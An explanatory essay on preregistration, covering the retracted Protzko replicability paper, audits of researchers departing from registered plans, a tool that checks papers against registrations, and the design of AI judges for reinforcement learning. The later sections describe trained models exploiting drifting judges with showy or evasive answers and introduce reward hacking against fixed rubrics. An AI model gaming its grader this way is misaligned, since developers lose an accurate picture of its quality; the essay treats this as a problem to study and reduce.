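The project began as a study of the decline effect, the tendency of findings to shrink or disappear when researchers repeat the original study. The Center for Open Science's *The Decline Effect* traces the project to a 2012 meeting of psychologists and researchers of extrasensory perception. Some blamed p-hacking or poor samples for the decline, while others thought that observing an effect might itself make it fade. Four laboratories then designed a test to exclude the ordinary explanations. Each laboratory explored as usual until it found something promising, then ran a large preregistered study to confirm it. All four laboratories, including the one that had made the discovery, then repeated that study.

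Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023), in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, reported replications of 16 findings. Of the replications, 86% gave a significant result in the predicted direction, and the effects were 97% as large as in the confirmatory studies. Earlier projects had found replication effects about half the size of the originals. Because the effects had not declined, the paper became one about the success of the methods. The Center for Open Science's *The Reforms Are Working* said that these methods "are indeed associated with high replicability".

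The study couldn't show an association, because all 16 findings had gone through the same process. The only comparison was with earlier projects, whose findings might have been harder to replicate for other reasons. The team checked one such reason by asking 1,180 people to predict the results of its own studies and those of an earlier project. Its own results were no easier to predict, so it probably hadn't just picked obvious effects. But all 16 findings came from simple two-group experiments that people could complete online, which may replicate better than most.

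Protzko and colleagues wrote that they had preregistered all "confirmatory tests, replications and analyses", both for the individual studies and for the project as a whole, and they gave a link. Within weeks, Bak-Coleman and Devezer followed the link and found detailed instructions for calculating other quantities, but nothing about comparing replicability with rigorous methods and no definition of replicability.

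Hullman (2023), in *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec*, searched the project's public files for the missing plan. A 2018 document covered the decline effect, and the analysis it described was in the paper's appendix. Another, from 2019, listed exploratory analyses that weren't in the paper. The team added the files containing the main results about a year later.

The missing definition mattered because the success rate depended on it. Protzko and colleagues counted a replication as successful if it was significant in the predicted direction, even if the effect was much smaller than before. They also included laboratories' replications of their own findings. Bak-Coleman and Devezer preferred a measure from the paper's supplement, the share of independent replications that fell within the confirmatory study's confidence interval. Thomas and Jeroen (2024) point out in *Shall we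 do it Again?* that the rate was 71% by that measure.

The lower figure is better than it looks, because even when two studies of the same size measure the same effect, the second estimate falls within the first one's 95% interval only about 83% of the time. This happens because both estimates contain error. Either measure is defensible, so the team needed to choose one before seeing the data.

*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper on September 24, 2024, after investigating for more than seven months. According to its notice, the authors had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test, had not preregistered the analyses behind the title's claim despite saying they had, had chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had reported data and analyses incompletely. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Hullman (2024) describes reviewing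 the paper late in the investigation. The authors had also written that they preregistered their pilot studies, but Hullman found only a handful of those plans.

According to Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*, the authors responded, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." They planned to submit a new paper. One of the critics, commenting on Hullman's post, disagreed that this was an embarrassing mistake, arguing that the paper had obscured the project's original purpose and that the authors had left out unfavorable results or moved them to the supplement. The public files show that the statement about preregistration was false, but they can't establish what anyone intended.

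The journal also bears some responsibility, since two of its reviewers had asked about the pilot studies before publication. Gelman commented that journals would have to retract vast numbers of papers if they applied the same standard to everyone. This is probably true, and it suggests that the unusual thing about the case was how closely people examined it.

### How often psychologists depart from their plans

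In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined all 23 articles that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They compared each of the 27 preregistered studies in these articles with its plan and sent the findings to each study's authors for comment.

Two studies followed their plans, one disclosed all of its departures, 15 disclosed only some, and nine disclosed none. The most common changes were to the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the statistical analysis. The sample is small and comes from the first psychologists to try preregistration, so some departures may reflect inexperience. But these psychologists had asked for a badge that advertised their plans, which should have made them more careful than most. PLOS's *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization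 Trap* also discusses these results.

*Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2023) compared only hypotheses, but used a larger sample of 459 preregistrations and the resulting articles. In 52% of studies, the authors had left out at least one registered hypothesis, in 57% they had added at least one, and in 18% they had changed the direction of a prediction. Replication studies had fewer such changes, perhaps because the original study had already set the hypothesis.

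Van den Akker's team expected the added and changed hypotheses to be statistically significant more often than the rest, but didn't find sufficient evidence of this. In the 2009 audit of medical trials, by contrast, most of the changes that the auditors could classify favored a significant result. Psychologists may therefore be changing their hypotheses for many reasons, including reviewers' requests and forgetfulness. A reader who sees only the article can't tell which hypotheses were in the registered plan.

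A second study by van den Akker and colleagues, published in 2024, examined 300 preregistrations in full. Many lacked the detail another researcher would need to run the study, and undisclosed departures were again frequent. Plans written on longer, more structured templates were usually more complete. On their blog Data Colada, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn objected to the study's comparison of two registries, the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted. About 85% of the OSF plans came from a contest run by the Center for Open Science, and the prize gave entrants an extra reason to write a good plan. The three run AsPredicted, so they have a stake in the comparison, but anyone can check where the plans came from. Their objection doesn't affect the finding that departures are common.

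All of these comparisons rely on what authors wrote, and some choices leave no trace in the text. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 articles from 2024 and 2025 using the original data. The teams fully succeeded 58% of the time when they started from the final data set, but only 28% when they started from the raw data. To turn raw data into a final data set, researchers clean the data, exclude participants and construct variables. Exclusions were also among the most common departures in Claesen's sample. Even when a paper repeats a plan's exact exclusion rule word for word, it may be impossible to confirm that the researchers applied it.

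### Ways around a plan

Suppose researchers are testing whether a meditation app reduces exam anxiety in 200 students. They have several ways to preregister the study and keep their freedom:

- Vague wording. The plan names "anxiety" as the outcome. The researchers measure heart rate and give two questionnaires, then report whichever improved most.
- An undisclosed change. According to the plan, they will exclude students who opened the app fewer than five times. In the paper, they exclude those who opened it fewer than ten times and describe the study as preregistered.
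- Several registrations with one reported. The researchers file five plans for the same study, each with a different primary outcome, and cite the one that worked. If the outcomes are independent and the app does nothing, they have a 23% chance of at least one false positive.
- Registration after the results are known. They finish the study, see that the app helped with sleep, and file a plan predicting this before "starting" data collection. The time stamp is genuine, but the order of events is not. In 1866 the logician John Venn described a similar trick, in which a man shoots at a barn door and then chalks a target around the bullet hole.
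- Unregistered hypotheses. The app helps only first-year students, and the researchers write in the introduction that they expected first-years to benefit most.

Filing a false date or hiding four of five plans is hard to do innocently, but the other problems can easily happen by accident. A researcher who writes the paper two years after the plan may misremember the cutoff, and a vague plan may have seemed clear to the person who wrote it.

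They also need different checks. Comparing the paper with the plan can reveal a changed cutoff or an added hypothesis. It can't reveal four other plans, especially if the registry allows them to stay private, and it can't show that the data already existed. For that, someone has to search for other registrations and look at the dates on the data files. A vague plan is the hardest to deal with, because there is nothing definite for the paper to contradict. (An AI judge can go wrong even with a clear plan, by ignoring a rubric it wrote itself.)

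### Checking plans with language models

Few people make even the simplest of these comparisons. In a survey of reviewers for medical journals, only 34% had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. The work is also slow. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, describes checking a preregistered paper on honesty pledges. The blogger compared only the first of the paper's four studies with its plan, and even that took some effort.

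*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that uses language models to speed up the comparison of papers with their registered plans. Malte Elson, a coauthor, had been among the reviewers who questioned the pilot studies in the Protzko paper.

The user supplies a registration and a paper, and chooses which items to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. RegCheck then works as follows:

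1. It removes the reference lists and splits both documents into short, overlapping passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage, and the definition of each item, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. RegCheck selects the passages closest in meaning to the item, and a keyword search adds some that this step narrowly missed.
3. A language model reads the selected passages from both documents and gives one of three verdicts: deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence.
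4. The report shows the verdict beside the exact quotations, so that the user can check it.

Cummins and colleagues give several reasons not to upload both documents to an ordinary chatbot instead. Small changes in a prompt can greatly affect the answer. In one earlier study, adding or removing a colon in the required output format shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. When a chatbot compares every item in one reply, an early mistake can also affect later verdicts. For example, wrongly labeling the hypotheses as mismatched makes it more likely to label the analyses as mismatched too. RegCheck therefore makes a separate request for each item by default. Developers who use an AI judge to score an answer on a list of criteria could likewise make a separate request for each criterion.

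Cummins and colleagues illustrate the tool with an invented trial of a diabetes drug. Five of the eleven items show the range of its verdicts:

| Item | Registration | Paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 2 mg of the drug once a week, or a placebo | The same | No deviation |
| Primary outcome | Change in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar | Share of patients with HbA1c below 7% | Deviation |
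| Kidney function that excludes a patient | Filtration rate below 30 mL/min | Filtration rate below 45 mL/min | Deviation |
| Sample size | 300 | 212, after slow recruitment | Deviation |
| Secondary outcome | Change in body weight | No matching passage found | Insufficient evidence |

The changed outcome is a serious problem, and a tired reviewer could easily miss it because both versions concern HbA1c at week 24. The smaller sample is also a deviation, but the invented paper discloses and explains it. The tool leaves the user to decide which departures matter. The body weight result might be unreported, or it might be in a supplement the user didn't upload.

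So far, only the developers and close colleagues have tested RegCheck, and only informally. They found it generally very accurate, and it often caught changes that team members had missed. They warn that it can flag departures that aren't there and miss real ones, and they don't yet know how often it makes either error. They plan to compare its results with those of human coders in psychology, medicine and economics. Because people often disagree about what counts as a departure, the goal is for RegCheck to agree with the coders at least as well as the coders agree with one another. The team also plans to test it on artificial papers with planted inconsistencies, where the right answer is known, although such papers may be easier to read than real ones.

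RegCheck's missing error rates matter less than they would if the tool worked alone, because a user can check a quotation in seconds. False negatives are the greater worry, since a user who sees "no deviation" has little reason to keep reading, and a passage that RegCheck failed to select never reaches the language model.

RegCheck might not have exposed the Protzko paper by itself. If asked how the 2018 plan defined replicability, it would probably have returned "insufficient evidence", because the plan didn't define it. That result would have been correct, but someone would still have had to notice that the authors claimed it did.

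### Whether a departure harms the test

Some critics think that comparing studies with their registered plans checks the wrong thing. Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is informative about a theory only if the statistical model follows closely from that theory. Suppose psychologists believe that social contact improves mood, and they register the prediction that commuters who talk to a stranger will feel happier. If the commuters don't, the psychologists can decide that the conversations were too short. They can follow the plan exactly and still keep the theory whatever the result. Szollosi and colleagues also saw little reason to expect that writing a plan would lead anyone to a better theory.

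*A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, a reply from a supporter of preregistration, partly agrees, conceding that "work that has been preregistered can be worthless". Gelman similarly argues in *Why I like preregistration (and it's not about p-hacking)* (2025) that a plan makes bad science harder to do but doesn't turn it into good science.

Devezer, who later helped expose the Protzko paper, raised a more technical objection with colleagues in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021). They argued that an analysis chosen after seeing the data can be valid, and warned that a plan can be statistically faulty.

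A registered analysis can be wrong. For example, researchers might randomly assign 20 classes of 25 pupils to a new reading course or the usual one, and register a test that treats all 500 pupils as independent. But pupils in the same class share a teacher, so their scores may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, the variance of a class average is $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$ times what the test assumes. If the new course had no effect, the test would then give a significant result about 29% of the time instead of 5%. The researchers would mislead readers if they followed this plan instead of switching to a test that accounts for classes.

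Suppose researchers measure two independent outcomes and report the one with the lower p-value. If they require $p < 0.0253$ instead of $p < 0.05$, the overall false-positive rate is $1 - (1-0.0253)^2$, or 5%, so the test is still valid even though they chose the outcome after seeing the data.

This works only if readers know how many outcomes there were. For the best of ten outcomes, the threshold would have to be 0.0051. So the researchers don't strictly need a preregistration, but readers need some reason to believe the number of outcomes they report. Hullman suggested that the dispute is partly about how much transparency, as opposed to trust, scientists owe one another. Lakens (2024) replied that readers may reasonably want to scrutinize their peers' claims instead of trusting them. The Protzko case supports Lakens, because trust had already failed. *The Torture of Straw Men*, another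 reply to Devezer and colleagues, argues that both of the main schools of statistics can justify treating a prediction differently from a pattern found by searching.

Lakens also addresses when researchers should abandon a plan, using the idea of a severe test, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo developed. A claim passes a severe test if it passes and would probably have failed had it been false. If $C$ is the claim and $E$ is a passing result, $P(E \mid \text{not } C)$ must be low, while $P(E \mid C)$ should be high so that a true claim has a good chance of passing. Preregistration is useful only because it lets other people assess $P(E \mid \text{not } C)$, so a departure is bad only if it makes the test less severe or hides how severe it was.

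Lakens's *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) lists five situations that can justify a departure: an unforeseen event, an error in the plan, missing information, a violated statistical assumption, and a false background assumption behind the test. The lightning strike in Olken's Kenyan example was an unforeseen event. The faulty test in the reading experiment was an error in the plan, and correcting it lowers $P(E \mid \text{not } C)$ from 29% to about 5%. In each case, Lakens wants researchers to report the change and explain how it affects the severity of the test.

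The reason for the change is not enough to rule out bias, however, because researchers can have a good reason and still use it selectively. The corrected reading test is stricter than the registered one, so it can never make a nonsignificant result significant. Researchers who notice the error may instead be tempted to keep the registered test because it gave a significant result, and in that case following the plan is the biased choice. More often the new analysis could help or hurt, and it helps to ask whether the researchers would have made the same change if the results had gone the other way. Developers who rewrite a rubric after a disappointing training run could ask themselves the same question.

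The appeal to severity answers Devezer's objection better than Szollosi's. It explains why making a justified correction is better than following a faulty plan, but it can't provide a theory that makes definite predictions.

By this standard, Protzko and colleagues were free to change the subject of their paper from the decline effect to replicability. The replications were real, and ignoring their success would have been odd. But if the effects had declined, the team would presumably have written about the decline, so their favorable conclusion about rigorous methods had passed a much weaker test than the word "preregistered" implied. If they had disclosed that they chose the measure after seeing the data, readers could have taken that into account.

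## AI judges that write their criteria before reading the answer

When a researcher departs from a registered plan, critics can compare the plan with the paper. Many AI judges have no such plan, because they write their criteria while reading the answer they are about to score. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls the resulting problem principle drift. According to the paper's summary, such a judge shifts its standards to favor the answer it has just read. The model being trained then learns to write flashy or evasive answers that score well, without getting better at the task.

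The proposed remedy is to reverse the order, as Uhlmann and Cohen did when they had evaluators rate hiring criteria before reading about the candidate. In the usual design, the judge draws its criteria from P(criteria | question, answer). The new judge, called IP-GRM (for "independent principle generative reward model"), works in two steps:

1. It writes criteria from the question alone, drawing them from P(criteria | question).
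2. It reads the answer and scores it against those criteria, drawing from P(judgment, score | question, criteria, answer).

The model page, *IP-GRM for Creative Writing*, lists a judge with 16 billion parameters, about 8,000 training examples that pair criteria with judgments, and a smaller writing model trained using the judge's scores. The conference summary reports that models trained with this method were more stable during training, harder to fool, and better at creative writing, safety and reasoning tasks. It gives no figures for these gains, so it is hard to tell how large they were, or how much came from writing the criteria first rather than from training the judge on good examples.

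### What independence requires

The model page states the goal as a condition, I(criteria; answer | question) = 0. The quantity $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. For a single question, with criteria $c$ and answers $a$, it is

$$I=\sum_{c,a}p(c,a)\log_2\frac{p(c,a)}{p(c)\,p(a)}.$$

It is zero when someone who knows the question can't guess the criteria any better after seeing the answer.

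Suppose the prompt asks for a short story about a lighthouse, and the trained model writes ornate stories half the time and plot-driven ones the other half. The judge grades each story on one criterion, either imagery or plot. If it reads the story before choosing, it picks imagery for 90% of the ornate stories and plot for 90% of the plot-driven ones. The mutual information between the kind of story and the criterion is 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1. If the judge chooses before reading, it picks imagery half the time for both kinds of story, and the mutual information is zero.

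Now suppose the model also tries a balanced story, which is fairly good on both criteria. The average scores out of 10 would be:

| Story | Imagery | Plot | Judge reads first | Judge picks the criterion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Plot-driven | 4 | 9 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The judge that reads the stories before writing its criteria ranks the balanced story last, because each lopsided story is usually judged on the criterion it does best on. Training with this judge would push the model to do one thing showily and neglect the rest. As in the police chief example, the bias comes entirely from the choice of criteria.

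Requiring a judge to write its criteria before reading the answer does not ensure that the criteria are good. A judge that wrote "longer is better" for every question would meet the requirement.

### One set of criteria for all answers to a prompt

Writing the criteria first also lets the judge reuse them. IP-GRM works with a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. If answer $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its advantage is

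$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. IP-GRM writes one set of criteria per prompt, stores it, and applies it to every answer in the group.

Using the same criteria for every answer in a group saves computation and makes the comparison fairer. Suppose one answer would score 7 under strict criteria and 9 under lenient ones, and a slightly worse answer would score 6 and 8. If the judge writes strict criteria for the better answer and lenient ones for the worse, the worse answer wins by 8 to 7. With shared criteria, the better answer wins by one point whether the criteria are strict or lenient, and subtracting the group's mean score removes the effect of strictness.

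The drawback is that a bad set of criteria distorts the scores of the whole group in the same direction. A judge that wrote new criteria for each answer would make more varied mistakes, some of which would cancel out.

### Judges that depart from their own criteria

The independence condition covers the wording of the criteria, but the judge can still decide what "rich imagery" means, or how much it should count, after reading the story in the second step.

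*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely judges' verdicts follow their stated criteria. It used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions in which a judge compares each model's answer with one from a baseline model. The instructions set the same five criteria for every question (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style) and told the judge to use no others. The judge compared the answers on each criterion, considered how to weight the criteria for that question, and gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. Because the criteria were the same for every question, they did not depend on the answers.

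Feuer and colleagues then tried to predict each overall verdict $o_i$ from the judge's own scores $f_{i1},\dots,f_{i5}$ on the five criteria:

$$o_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij}+\varepsilon_i.$$

A second version added squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. The unexplained variance is $1-R^2$ for the better-fitting version, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in verdicts that the scores explain.

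| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

In the worst case, the judge's own scores on the five criteria explained less than a tenth of the variation in its verdicts.

Some of the unexplained variance may come from judges following their instructions, which invited them to change the weights from question to question. Suppose a judge scores two uncorrelated criteria and bases its verdict entirely on the first for half of the questions and entirely on the second for the rest. A regression with one set of weights would leave 50% of the variance unexplained. Changing the weights accounts for less of the variance if the scores are strongly correlated, because the weights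 then hardly affect the verdict. Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If individual judgments were correlated that strongly, the same change of weights would leave only about 3.5% unexplained.

Technical failures could also have inflated the highest figures. The software recorded "no preference" for about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's replies in the relevant settings because it couldn't extract a score. But for QwQ-32B, about 60% was unexplained even in a setting where such failures were below 1%. All of these judges are older models, and newer ones may do better.

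A more basic limitation is that unexplained variance doesn't distinguish bias from noise. A judge that reached its verdicts partly at random could leave as much variance unexplained as one that consistently departed from its criteria to favor a certain kind of answer, but only the second would give a trained model something to exploit. When Feuer and colleagues analyzed the benchmark's final ratings of whole models, the criteria explained nearly all of the variation. They concluded that the ratings hide the judges' inconsistency. But much of that inconsistency may have been random and averaged out over hundreds of questions, which would make it less of a problem in training.

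Explicit aggregation makes the verdict depend on the judge's scores for the individual criteria, but the judge may not have assessed each criterion independently. Good answers are often better in several ways at once, so some correlation between the scores is normal. But correlations above 0.93 are what one would expect if the judge formed an overall impression first and then chose scores to match. When the judge scored each criterion in isolation in Feuer's tests, the scores changed a great deal, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

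Training a judge to pick winners accurately doesn't solve this problem. *RightDiff* (2026) trained judges to identify the differences between two answers that should decide which is better. When training rewarded only picking the right winner, the judges earned about as much reward for their choices, but the differences they cited matched the right ones less and less over 200 training steps. Simply adding a second reward for good reasons worked poorly, because a judge could earn it for plausible commentary even when it chose the wrong answer.

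### Earlier criteria and better criteria

A judge that sticks to its criteria still needs good ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tested how much the choice of criteria matters before they built their own judge, DeepSeek-GRM. They had GPT-4o write criteria (which they call principles) and score answers with them, four times for each example. They kept the criteria that led to the known right verdict. Two models then judged answers with no criteria, with criteria they wrote themselves, and with the filtered ones. The table shows how often each picked the best answer on two tests:

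| Judge and criteria | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, its own | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B, its own | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Having a judge write its own criteria made almost no difference to its accuracy in three of the four comparisons. The exception was Gemma on Chat Hard, which gained 4.9 points. The filtered criteria beat the judge's own in all four, by 1.5 to 4 points. Asking a judge to write down its standards is therefore not enough to improve its verdicts, and there is no obvious reason why asking earlier would make the standards better.

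The gain from filtering probably overstates what developers could achieve in practice. The filter needed the right verdicts, which nobody has for a new creative writing prompt. Choosing criteria because they gave the right result is also a kind of selection after the fact, so some of the criteria that passed may simply have favored the winning answer. Gemma also received criteria from GPT-4o, a stronger model, so filtering was not the only change.

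Liu and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-GRM to write better criteria. The model reads the answers first, then writes criteria and a critique, and then scores the answers. During training, its reward is +1 if it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. Without the criteria-writing step, its average score across several benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5. A judge can apparently learn to write useful criteria even after seeing the answers, at least for picking the best answer from a fixed set.

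Unlike IP-GRM, which stores its criteria, DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers up to 32 times, with new criteria each time, and add up the scores. This raised its average from 67.9 to 71.0, and to 72.8 when a second model discarded the half of the judgments that looked least reliable. A judge could also write several sets of criteria from the question alone and average the results, which would keep the criteria independent of the answers and limit the harm from one bad set.

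One training result supports the worry about judges that decide too early. When Liu and colleagues generated training examples, they sometimes told the judge which answer was best. The judge then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. A judge trained only on examples made with these hints scored slightly lower than one trained only on examples made without them (67.4 against 68.0), though a judge trained on a mixture scored highest, at 68.8.

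### Criteria written from the differences between answers

Suppose someone asks for a toast for a colleague's retirement. A judge that has seen only the request might list three criteria: a warm tone, a suitable length and some mention of the colleague's career. Two toasts meet all three, but one includes a cruel joke about the colleague's age. A judge that compares the toasts will notice the joke, but one that uses only its list will give them equal rewards, and the model being trained would learn nothing from the pair.

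This is the case for the opposite design, which Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, call OpenRS. Their judge always compares two answers:

1. It lists the main differences in meaning between them.
2. It writes weighted criteria for this pair, based on those differences.
3. It gives the pair a score from −2 to 2 on each criterion, depending on which answer is better and by how much.
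4. Software computes the weighted average of the scores.

For example, if one answer scores +2 on a criterion with weight 3 and −1 on a criterion with weight 1, its overall score is (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25. In the benchmark tests, the judge repeats the scoring with the answers in the other order, and the result counts only if it is the same in both orders.

OpenRS does fix a document in advance, called the meta-rubric, which sets out how the judge should write criteria, which ones to prioritize and which failures to treat as unacceptable. Jia and colleagues refined it on about 2,000 pairs of answers with human preferences, separate from the benchmarks, and it stays the same during judging. A pre-analysis plan can similarly include a rule such as "take logarithms if the data are skewed", so that the analysis depends on the data in a way the researchers chose beforehand. If the plan defines "skewed",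 two people applying that rule would usually do the same thing, but a language model has much more room to interpret a meta-rubric.

Because the judge applies the same criteria to both answers, it also can't hold each one to the standard that suits it best, as in the lighthouse example. It can still choose criteria that favor one answer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may form a preference as soon as it sees both answers, and that their design reduces this risk without eliminating it.

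They tested several versions with the same model, Qwen3-235B, as the judge. The benchmarks measure how often the judge prefers the answer that people or answer keys have marked as better:

| Version | RewardBench v2 | PPE Preference (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Full OpenRS | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| Both answers visible, but no list of differences | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
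| Original meta-rubric, before refinement | 85.4% | 74.6% |

Writing the criteria from the question alone lowered accuracy by 4.5 and 6.8 points. Because the model was the same throughout, this is the most direct evidence that criteria written without seeing the answers miss things. Most of the gain came from letting the judge see the answers (2.7 of the 4.5 points and 5.1 of the 6.8), although Jia and colleagues emphasize the list of differences.

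The comparison may be somewhat unfair to blind criteria. Jia and colleagues refined the meta-rubric for judging pairs, and nobody had trained the judge to write good criteria from a question alone, which the IP-GRM examples are meant to teach. The last row shows that the quality of the fixed document mattered slightly more than the timing of the criteria.

### Designs that plan first

EvalPlanner, from Meta, is the best-known attempt to make a judge plan before it evaluates. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide a judgment into a plan $z$, its execution $e$ and a verdict $y$. For an instruction $x$ and answers $a$ and $b$, the probability of a verdict is

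$$p(y\mid x,a,b)=\sum_{z}\sum_{e}p(y\mid e,z,x,a,b)\,p(e\mid z,x,a,b)\,p(z\mid x).$$

The last factor depends only on the instruction, as IP-GRM also requires. To create the first training examples, Saha and colleagues had a model write plans without seeing the answers, then carry out each plan several times. They trained the judge to prefer the plans and executions that led to correct verdicts.

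In one example, a user wants only the name and type of a restaurant from a short description. The judge's plan is to check that the response gives both accurately and includes nothing else. One response adds the location and price, so it loses. The plan also mistakenly gives the type as "French pub", and the judge then faults both responses for writing "pub". The mistake did not affect the result because it counted equally against both responses, but it could easily have decided the result if only one had written "French pub".

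The separation between plan and answers is weaker in use than the formula suggests. The finished judge already has both answers in its input when it writes the plan, and so did the partly trained judge that wrote the plans for the second round of training. EvalPlanner may have learned to plan without regard to the answers, but nothing prevents them from influencing the plan. IP-GRM prevents that influence by using a separate first step.

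OpenRS scores much higher than EvalPlanner on the two benchmarks for which both have results:

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | 69.5% | 48.6% |
| EvalPlanner with Llama-3.3-70B | 82.1% | 56.6% |
| RationaleRM with Qwen3-30B | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| OpenRS with Qwen3-30B | 91.1% | 86.4% |
| OpenRS with Qwen3-235B | 93.0% | 91.6% |

Most of the gap probably has little to do with when the judge writes its criteria. EvalPlanner improved on its starting model by 12.6 and 8 points, but that model was weak, especially on JudgeBench. RationaleRM, a trained judge that doesn't use OpenRS, scored only about 4 points lower on each benchmark than OpenRS with a Qwen3 model of the same size. The gap between EvalPlanner and the largest version of OpenRS on JudgeBench was 35 points.

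A similar problem affects the comparison between EvalPlanner and DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its criteria after reading the answers. On the PPE benchmark, EvalPlanner averaged 67.9% and DeepSeek-GRM averaged 65.2% with its best voting method. But the untrained Llama model already scored 65.8%, so planning first added only about two points.

Saha and colleagues also found that the form of the plan matters. In a smaller experiment, judges with free-form plans scored 86.8% on the benchmark RewardBench, while judges limited to lists of criteria scored 83.9%, about the same as the untrained model's 84.0%. A free-form plan can include a worked answer or a test to run, which may be more useful than a list of criteria. This also suggests that committing to a plan early helps little if the plan is generic.

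### Predicting preferences and resisting exploitation

An AI judge should not necessarily use the criteria that best predict people's choices. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society*, asked a language model what makes one scientific paper appear stronger than another. Without seeing any papers, it mostly gave conventional answers such as theoretical rigor. They then showed it pairs of condensed conference papers, told it which paper in each pair reviewers had scored higher, and asked it to explain why. Over four rounds it produced 20 explanations, which together covered 97% of the pairs. The explanations that gained most in importance concerned storytelling and how researchers connect their paper to other work.

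The reviewers' written comments resembled the blind criteria more. How often they mentioned a criterion correlated at 0.49 with its importance in the model's blind answers, but at −0.14 with its importance after the model had seen the pairs. The reviewers apparently rewarded good storytelling without admitting it, or perhaps without noticing. (The model knew which papers had won, so some of its explanations may be rationalizations.)

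Jia and colleagues could cite this as evidence that blind criteria miss what matters to people. But conference organizers who want to reward rigor might prefer blind criteria for that reason. Benchmarks such as PPE Preference can't settle the disagreement, because they count a judgment as correct when it matches people's choices. Part of OpenRS's advantage on such benchmarks could come from predicting tastes that a developer wouldn't want to train into a model.

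Benchmarks also don't test for the problem that IP-GRM is supposed to fix, because their answers come from models that never had a chance to adapt to the judge. A judge with drifting standards could score well on them and still be easy to exploit in training. A model in training can also learn to exploit fixed criteria.

Jia and colleagues tested OpenRS in training by giving the same model three kinds of reward and comparing the results on five benchmarks. The model averaged 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with a version of OpenRS that scores one answer at a time, and 71.3 with full OpenRS. Most of the gain over the conventional reward came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. On another, EQ-Bench, it fell by one point. The model also became more opinionated and emotionally expressive, which Jia and colleagues welcomed. This may be an improvement,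 or it may be the kind of showiness that principle drift is said to reward.

This experiment didn't include a judge that wrote its criteria from the question alone, so we can't tell whether OpenRS's advantage over such blind criteria carries over to training. A fair test would train two copies of a model with the same judge, one using blind criteria and the other using criteria based on the answers, and have people or a stronger judge compare the results.

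Developers may be able to combine the two designs. Scientists often run a pilot study to find out what is worth measuring, then fix their plan and collect new data. A judge could likewise compare a few old answers to a prompt, write criteria based on their differences, and fix them before scoring any new answers. The criteria would cover the cruel joke in the retirement toast if one of the old answers contained something similar, and the judge still couldn't adjust them to fit a new answer.

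## Training a model against a fixed rubric

Criteria set before a model gives its first answer can't shift to fit that answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against such criteria and examined what else went wrong. Each prompt had its own rubric from an existing collection, and the rubrics stayed the same throughout training. Because the judge could not choose or change the criteria, any gap between the scores and the quality of the answers had to come from how the judge applied the rubric or from what the rubric left out.

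Most experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with about 12,500 training prompts in medicine and 19,800 in science. The training method was again GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt.

### From rubric to reward

For each criterion $k$, with weight $w_k$, the judge decides whether the criterion describes the answer ($g_k=1$) or not ($g_k=0$). A positive weight marks something a good answer should have, and a negative weight marks a fault. The reward is

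$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}.$$

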